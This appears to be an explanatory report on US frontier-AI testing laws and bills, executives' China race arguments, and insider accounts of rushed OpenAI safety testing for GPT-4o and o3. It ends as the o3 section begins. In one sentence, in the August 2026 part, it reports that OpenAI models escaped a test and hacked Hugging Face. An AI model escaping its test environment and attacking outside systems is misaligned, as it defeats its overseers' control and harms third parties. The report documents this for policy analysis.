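# What AI executives tell policymakers about China and what insiders say about rushed safety testing

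## Pre-release testing, the competing companies and the kinds of testing mandate

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build them. Before a company releases a new model, its staff usually do pre-release testing, checking it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. No American law in force sets how long this testing must last. In 2025 and 2026, state legislatures and Congress debated how much testing the law should require, and the companies' executives took part.

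### From the end of training to release

Developers train a model by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, until the model produces useful text, code or images. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This process produces several versions, and testers often start on an early one while their colleagues are still working on the final one.

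Testers first check whether the model could break into computer systems, act outside its developer's control, or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The company compares the results with thresholds it wrote down beforehand. A low score proves little on its own, because a model may fail at a task it could manage with better instructions, more attempts or the right software. Testers therefore spend much of their time trying to get the model to perform at its best.

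Other testers attack the safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. They reword forbidden requests, or break them into harmless-looking pieces, and see whether the model complies. When an attack works, engineers change the model or the filters around it. The testers then have to test again, because a fix can fail or weaken something else.

Many companies also bring in outside evaluators. Some are private research groups, such as METR and Apollo Research. Others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to the CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course, Increasing Oversight of AI* (2026). Outside evaluators depend on the company for access. They tend to test late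 because they need a version close to the final one for their results to apply to what the public will use.

Finally, management reads the results and decides whether to release the model, hold it back, add safeguards or offer it only to selected customers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill before the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to describe much the same steps in public: their risk thresholds, their assessment of the model against them, their use of third parties, and their decision to deploy. The bill also covers the decision to use a model inside the company, which can come well before a public launch.

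When the launch date is fixed, delays in training reduce the time left for testing. Suppose a company plans to have a nearly finished model eight weeks before launch, but training overruns by three weeks. The testers then have five weeks. They can run fewer tests or rely on results from an earlier version, which may no longer apply. Outside evaluators, and anyone who needs to repeat a test after a fix, may lose most of their time. A serious problem found in the last week also puts managers in an awkward position, because they must judge the risk after promising the launch to customers and investors.

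Compressed testing is pre-release testing done in much less time than the testers had planned for or been given before. One possible cause is the product calendar, a company's own launch dates, events and sales targets, which came up in insiders' accounts of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 launches. Another is pressure from a competitor. The two are hard to separate because a company may choose its launch date with a competitor's launch in mind.

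### The competing companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers as of December 2026. Reuters named them as the three companies with the most advanced American models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, also build large models. A domestic rival is an American company that competes with the one launching a model, so each of these companies is a domestic rival of the others. They compete for many of the same customers, and would do so even if no Chinese company existed.

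The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax and ByteDance (Doubao). Most release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have published the weights of their main models, and Alibaba has done so for much of the Qwen family. ByteDance has mostly kept its strongest models closed.

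American companies tend to keep the weights of their best models private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to theirs, although OpenAI and Google have published weights for smaller models. But Meta became known in the field for its open-weight Llama models, and Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, by months on most measures.

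A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model, with no exception for foreign companies. However, an order would be much harder to enforce against a company that trains its models in China and posts them online.

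### Four kinds of testing mandate

A testing mandate is a law that requires a developer to test a model, or to have it tested, before or after release. Laws and bills described this way differ greatly in how long they could delay a release, and they fall into four kinds: those that require developers to publish a safety framework, those that require independent audits, those that require testing before release, and those that let the government block a release. Some bills combine several of these.

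#### Publishing a safety framework

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish one. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

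On its own, a requirement to publish documents can delay a launch only by the time it takes to finish them. For example, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The company still chooses its tests and how long to spend on them. However, SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. A company that promised a month of testing and then allowed a week would be breaking the law. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much testing the company has promised, which gives it a reason to promise little.

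Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

#### Independent audits

An audit law requires an outsider to check whether a company has followed its own framework. Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require such an audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start on January 1, 2028. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

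A yearly audit affects compressed testing indirectly, because it does not delay any particular launch. Managers who skip a promised test know that an auditor may find the gap months later. How much this deters them depends partly on the penalty, which Latham & Watkins put at a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

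#### Required testing before release

A law of this kind adds time directly, because the company cannot launch until someone has run the tests. No American law in force requires this of frontier models. The closest bill in Congress is S. 2938, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, so the delay would depend on how quickly the department worked and how much it asked for.

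In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill has not passed either chamber.

Federal pre-release testing is voluntary. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order under which the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order*). Participating companies give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before a planned release, according to the IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. A company in a hurry can offer less time or decline to take part. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that the bill would "put a little more process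 around it."

#### Government power to block a release

A blocking power would not delay most launches, but it could stop a single model for months. The most detailed version is in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

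According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. If a final order immediately followed a provisional one, the Secretary could hold a model back for 135 days before having to make a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

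The bill also includes published frameworks and annual audits. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier's assessment would be continuous. Trahan's office does not describe it as an approval that a company must obtain before each launch, so the bill does not require testing before release. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

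Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft. According to Stan, it would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and would place a duty of care on developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that a company is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat and one of the negotiators, also wants developers to test their models with government experts, which would bring the draft closer to required testing. The negotiators had not published any text when Stan wrote in mid-September.

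#### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from a longer proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that proposal in June 2026 as a discussion draft, to gather comments before formal introduction (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would bar states from imposing new duties of their own on the same subjects, and Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

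One supporter, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the chamber would not act on AI before the November elections. The Senate talks had stalled by late September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Late in the year, AI bills were still pending and members were looking ahead to the new Congress in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bills that do not pass by then lapse, and sponsors have to reintroduce them.

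Arguing against federal intervention, Johnson told reporters on September 15 that the companies could regulate themselves and that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China." The warning about China is a race claim, a statement that the United States must move fast in AI because China would otherwise overtake it. A moratorium would go much further than any of the four kinds of testing mandate, but AI executives have also made race claims about safety rules.

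Executives have told legislators that testing mandates could cost the United States its lead over China. People who worked on particular launches have more often blamed rushed testing on a fixed launch date or on domestic rivals. Do these explanations conflict, and what does their difference imply for the argument that mandates would help China win?

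## How executives use competition with China in policy settings

A race claim combines a call for speed with a warning about China. An executive who warns only that a law would slow innovation has made only the first part of the claim. At a congressional hearing, the two parts can come from different people, as when a senator brings up China and the witness brings up speed.

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Senators had called him in over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, not the testing of AI models, and he was trying to head off regulation of Facebook.

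Other executives have used the claim to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Wang wanted the military to adopt AI faster, and Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for a system that works at human level in many fields. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Transformer takes this account from The New Yorker, and it is based on the recollections of people who were there.

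So a race claim says little about testing until one knows which policy the speaker attached it to.

### Altman's Senate testimony in 2023 and 2025

When Altman first testified to Congress, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, he proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those with risky capabilities, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*. Requiring government permission would have gone further than most of the testing mandates that legislators debated in 2026. In his written statement, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. Outside experts had attacked the model, and the Alignment Research Center had checked whether it could carry out certain actions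 on its own. Altman offered the delay as evidence that OpenAI was responsible.

He returned on May 8, 2025, for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race." The other witnesses were Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centers. Ted Cruz, the chairman, opened by saying that America had to beat China and could choose between entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe."

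Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) contains the exchange that people remember. Cruz first asked each witness whether America or China was winning the AI race, how close China was, and how to make sure America won. Altman said America's lead was "not a huge amount of time" and that keeping it required infrastructure and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." Cruz then asked how much it would hurt America's chances of winning if the country followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI."

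"I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied.

Cruz had asked about requiring companies to get government approval before launching. A law can instead require testing, by the company or someone else, and leave the launch decision to the company. Lima-Strong conflates the two in the introduction to the transcript, and writes that Altman called it disastrous to require developers "to vet their systems before rolling them out," which is broader than anything Cruz asked.

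Cruz also brought up China. Altman did not name China in his answer, but he accepted the connection, saying he would add to his reply to Cruz's previous question, which was about China, because it touched on why prior approval "would be so bad." He then talked about computing power, algorithms and data. He worried about rules on training data that were "not competitive with the rest of the world," about the country's ability to make chips, and about customers turning to "a better product made from somebody else." None of his examples concerned how long companies spend on testing.

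Later in the hearing, a senator again brought up China and Altman again responded by talking about speed, this time in a discussion of state laws. Senator Cynthia Lummis said that the lead over China was shrinking to about six months, and asked Altman how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad" and would "slow us down," and asked for "one federal framework that is light touch."

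When Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe, Altman said that OpenAI's new products often reached the EU months later than other places because of a "long process before a model can go out." An American approval process could presumably delay products for Americans too. It would not by itself let a Chinese developer gain those months on OpenAI, since OpenAI could keep training its next model while the current one awaited approval.

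Some of Altman's other answers suggest that he did not oppose all safety rules. Senator Brian Schatz said nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary independent evaluations, Altman called external testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. But he was the only one of the four witnesses who did not say yes when asked whether NIST, the government's standards institute, needed to set AI standards. "I don't think we need it," he said. "It can be helpful."

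Altman told Schatz he had moved so far from licensing in two years because he had learned more about how the world works and was more afraid that policy "could go too far and have really bad consequences." Goldman points to changes at OpenAI, where half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by the summer of 2024 and nearly 20% of the company now worked in sales. Senators had also gone from wanting to talk about safety in 2023 to calling a hearing about winning in 2025. In keeping with that theme, Altman wrote in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), that American-led AI built on democratic values must prevail "over an authoritarian one." He did not name China, and most of his requests concerned infrastructure.

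### OpenAI's written submissions in 2025

OpenAI was blunter in writing. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. The company brought China into every policy proposal and wrote of "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI," meaning AI built under the Chinese Communist Party.

Transformer lists three things that OpenAI justified this way: building data centers faster, getting the government to use more AI, and loosening copyright limits on training data. The count of 30 shows how much OpenAI relied on the race claim in 2025. Testing is not on the list, however, so the count is weak evidence that the company used the claim against testing mandates.

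In an October submission to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) warned that a shortage of power threatened America's advantage in AI. It wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. Others can check these figures, but this part of the race with China has little to do with safety testing, since a testing mandate would neither speed up nor slow down the construction of power plants.

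OpenAI came closer to addressing safety law in an August letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. OpenAI (2025) asked people to imagine trying to win the Space Race if state-by-state rules had impeded the development of transistors, a comparison that implies a foreign rival. The company objected to a patchwork of laws that could "slow innovation without improving safety," and asked California to align its rules with national standards. The objection was to inconsistency between states, so a single national testing mandate would have met it.

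### Campaigns funded by investors, Meta and Greg Brockman

Investors made the most explicit use of competition with China to oppose mandatory safety testing. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

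Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already made the argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies but does not build, test or release frontier models itself, so its campaign is not evidence of how the developers' own executives thought about testing.

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 saying that the United States was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead." That description covers state laws of every sort, including those on privacy or children's use of chatbots. A group like this also lets a company benefit from the race claim without its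 executives having to defend it under questioning.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

Brockman, OpenAI's president, funds the committee with his own money and not the company's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). The committee campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. By September 2026, while Brockman was funding this campaign, OpenAI was publicly supporting several state bills. The Next Web suggests that the two positions are consistent if what matters is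 which state rules pass. OpenAI's staff and its president may also have wanted different things.

### Anthropic and export controls

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes claims about the AI race with China as strong as anyone's, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. He advocates tighter export controls, which limit the advanced chips American companies may sell to China. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described an "entente strategy" in which allied democracies would build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for becoming more democratic.

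Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in June 2026, even though it is among the strongest believers in a race with China. Believing in the race therefore does not automatically lead a company to oppose testing.

Amodei's remedy is export controls, which are meant to slow China down and so give the United States more time for testing. Executives who expect the controls to fail, or who sell chips, will find this argument less convincing. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to win, but they disagree about whether China should be able to buy American chips.

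Commercial interest may play a part on both sides. Nvidia would profit from selling more chips to China. Anthropic does not sell chips, but export controls that hold back Chinese developers also hold back some of its competitors. Transformer's article criticizes the whole race story and names Amodei as one of the people who did most to spread it in Washington, although the publication discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

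### OpenAI's position on testing mandates in 2026

OpenAI gradually moved back toward regulation during 2026. On June 3 it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes building a national framework on existing state laws and strengthening CAISI, the federal testing body. Its main requirements include evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, according to a markup by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). But the blueprint stopped short of what Cruz had described. In *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint*, Tech Jacks Solutions interprets the proposal as letting a federal body assess models and recommend changes, but not approve or block a release.

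In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called the process "reverse federalism," in which states agree on safeguards and Congress later adopts them. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had warned California Governor Gavin Newsom about a patchwork of state laws.

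In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after an accident in which its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026).

#### The Massachusetts dispute

OpenAI supported some state laws, but that summer it objected to an economic development bill that the Massachusetts Senate had passed. The bill would require independent reviews of the catastrophic risks of leading companies' frontier models at least once every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to follow Illinois instead, while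 Anthropic called the bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

The disagreement was over what outside reviewers should examine. The Illinois audits check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Massachusetts would have a similar yearly check and add evaluators to judge how dangerous the model is, regardless of that framework. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, likened the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection. He said the Massachusetts reviews would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

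Fowler also complained that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI said the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators feared. It based this argument on what American defenders would lose, without reference to Chinese competitors. A long delay also seems unlikely, because the reviews would follow a calendar rather than the company's launches, and the state could not stop a release because of a bad result. Staff would have to spend time helping the evaluators, though, and a company might choose to wait for a finding before launching.

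By early December the provision had not become law. The state House had passed its own version of the bill without any AI rules, and negotiators had been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. They have until January 5, 2027, after which the bill dies (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

#### The September request for national rules

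On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules. Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment." An alignment evaluation checks whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and a gate would require that check before launch.

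Lehane's reason was that the prospect of AI speeding up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments," according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Six days later he endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

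In the 16 months after Altman's "disastrous" remark, OpenAI apparently did not reverse its position on government approval, since the June blueprint left the decision to release a model with the company. It did move a long way on required testing, from a "light touch" framework to a compulsory evaluation before launch. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI had its domestic rivals in mind. It argues that the rules would cost large developers little because they already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply.

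### Which race claims were about testing mandates

The table sorts the claims by who made them and what they were for. "Partly" means the policy was close to a testing mandate, or was broader but could include one.

| Speaker | Kind of speaker | Policy at stake | About a testing mandate? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2017 | Executive | For government funding of OpenAI | No | Transformer |
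| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Executive | Against limits on technologies such as facial recognition | No | Transformer |
| Wang | Executive | For military use of AI | No | Transformer |
| Amodei | Executive | For export controls | No | Transformer |
| stopsb1047.com, 2024 | Investor-funded campaign | Against SB 1047 | Yes | Transformer |
| OpenAI, Action Plan comments, 2025 | Company | For data centers, government use of AI and looser copyright rules | Not among the uses listed | Transformer |
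| Altman, answering Cruz, 2025 | Executive | Against government approval before release | Partly; Cruz raised China | Lima-Strong |
| Altman, answering Lummis, 2025 | Executive | Against differing state laws | Partly; Lummis raised China | Lima-Strong |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Company | For more electricity | No | OpenAI |
| American Edge Project, 2025 | Group funded by Meta | Against differing state laws | Partly | Transformer |
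| Leading the Future, 2025 | Super PAC | Against policies said to help China | Partly | Transformer |

Only the SB 1047 campaign used the complete argument about a race with China against a testing mandate, and investors paid for that campaign. The executives came closest in their answers to Cruz. Smith, much like Altman, said the country should be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements," because they would slow innovation. Su agreed with Altman, and Intrator complained of a patchwork of regulations. Cruz had already raised the race in the question all four were answering.

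This complicates the usual account of executives invoking China against safety testing, but it does not clear them. Witnesses at a hearing about beating China know what "slow us down" will mean to the senators. Altman did not tell Cruz that required testing was different from prior approval, or that he had once favored licensing. Companies also lobby in private meetings that leave no transcript, so a list of public statements will miss what they said there.

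### Why executives say China could overtake

Executives give reasons for their claim that AI development is a race with China, though some critics regard the claim as a pretext. The reasons differ enough that evidence against one may not refute another.

Smith told the senators that the winner of the race with China will be whoever gets people in other countries to adopt their technology. He said that 18% of the world's people live in China and 4% in the United States, which leaves 78% elsewhere. His example was Huawei, the Chinese company that sold 5G telephone equipment around the world before American alternatives were ready. "Whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant," he said. Su added that adoption leads to more adoption, because more users attract more developers, who improve the technology.

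Altman told Schmitt that once people rely on a product for their hardest tasks, the company learns from them and improves it, and that a competitor with good chips and models cannot easily copy this process. He admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit," or arguing for what would benefit OpenAI. He also warned that a system built on technology America did not trust might contain back doors.

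Amodei's reason is that if AI becomes capable enough to decide economic and military contests, the country that builds it first may gain a permanent advantage. A lead of a few months could then matter enormously, even if hardly anyone abroad had adopted the technology yet.

Transformer mainly objects that the Chinese government does not appear to be racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" toward general AI. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their US competitors. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested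 $13 billion in OpenAI.

This counts against Amodei's version more than Smith's. A government can want its companies' models used in offices and factories everywhere without pursuing AGI, and a plan to spread AI through industry would probably help achieve that. But Amodei's argument doesn't depend entirely on what Beijing intends now, since a government can change its plans once it sees what a rival has built.

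## What insiders said about the GPT-4o and o3 launches

An insider account is a description of a launch by someone, named or anonymous, who worked on it or tested the model. Most accounts of rushed testing are anonymous. OpenAI staff who spoke to reporters in 2024 feared that they would face retaliation or break their nondisclosure agreements.

Testers know how many days the company allowed and which tests they had to drop. But management picks the launch date, and testers may have heard the reason secondhand or guessed at it. Reporters add background that readers can easily mistake for something the source said. They also probably hear more from people unhappy about a launch than from people who thought it went well.

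The most detailed insider accounts of rushed safety testing concern two OpenAI launches, GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Google employees had made a similar complaint in 2023, when they said their company rushed out its Bard chatbot.

### GPT-4o and the May launch date

GPT-4o works with speech and images as well as text. OpenAI presented it in a live webcast on May 13, 2024, and used it to power ChatGPT. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

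The Washington Post described the testing that July, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through the new procedure. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week to meet it, despite complaints from employees.

OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One of the sources said the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process."

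The invitation is good evidence that management expected to keep the date, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have released a model it knew to be dangerous. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said he had realized in April that time would be tight and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested, so the party could still go ahead.

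The representative also explained how the team had tried to fit testing into a week. It held practice runs in the weeks before the launch so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk ratings and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyze the results. Practice runs and booked evaluators speed up testing but do little to help people analyze the results.

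He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it." He said the team's view afterward was "Let's not do it again."

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process," though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had run extensive tests, held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. By promising more time, OpenAI came close to conceding that the time had been short. The company and its critics mostly agreed on how long the testing took but disagreed on whether it was enough.

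The three sources attributed the rushed testing to a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The Post's reporters presented this as part of a broader change at the company, whose leaders had been accused of putting commercial interests above public safety, and quoted two former employees in support. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." But Saunders had resigned in February, three months before the launch, and Leike was writing about the company in general. Their remarks make the sources' account more believable but don't explain why OpenAI's leaders chose that date.

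Nobody in the article explained why the launch had to happen in May. The sources did not blame a rival, American or Chinese.

Even so, the story changed slightly when others repeated it. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) reported that the preparedness representative said the timing was squeezed so that OpenAI would meet its launch date. In the original story, he conceded only that the timing was squeezed, and the three sources gave the launch date as the reason.

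### Google's conference as the reason for the date

That autumn, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) published interviews with current and former OpenAI employees and others who knew the company in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. One source said teams had only nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. The safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but said this date could not change.

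According to Kahn and colleagues, Google had "largely dictated" the deadline. Google planned to open its I/O developer conference on May 14, and the sources said OpenAI knew Google would show new AI features there and tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. The reporters wrote that OpenAI scheduled its own event for May 13 to draw attention away from Google.

The reporters cited their sources for the claim that OpenAI knew about Google's plans, but stated OpenAI's motive in their own words. They presumably learned the motive from the same people, but someone who knew how many hours the testers worked may not have been present when management chose the date. The timing gives some independent support for the motive, because OpenAI held its event the day before Google's.

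OpenAI denied the account and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. This is hard to reconcile with what the preparedness representative had told the Post. In April he was already planning around a tight date and had agreed on what to release if the tests went badly. A company that waited until its safety team was ready would not have needed the same plan.

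If Kahn and colleagues are right, OpenAI could not move its launch date because Google would not move its own, so the product calendar and competition with a domestic rival were the same explanation. Testers would have experienced this only as a deadline, which may be why the Post's sources mentioned the date but not Google.

The two articles also give different lengths of time, a week and nine days. The Post's week was for evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, while the nine days may have included other safety work. Both are far shorter than the six months OpenAI had allowed for GPT-4.

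#### Whether the hurry led to a mistake

One of the Fortune sources said testing was not entirely finished or verified when GPT-4o launched, although the safety team had preliminarily judged the model safe. Later, a researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. The researcher told colleagues the risk might be "high." OpenAI had said it would not release a model rated high in any category.

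OpenAI replied that the later ratings came from a flaw in the method and did not reflect the model's real risk. Its *GPT-4o system card*, the public record of the tests, rates three of the four risk categories low and persuasion borderline medium. Extra days of checking could plausibly have helped with a borderline result, but outsiders cannot tell which measurement was right.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, and that this affirmed its confidence in the assessment. People who later sued OpenAI over the model dispute that it was safe. Wide use is also weak evidence about catastrophic risks, which would show up rarely.

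### o3 and "competitive pressures"

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The Financial Times published Cristina Criddle's report on April 11, 2025, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). At the time, OpenAI hoped to release o3 as early as the following week. *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, a blog post by Goldbach (2025), transcribes the article.

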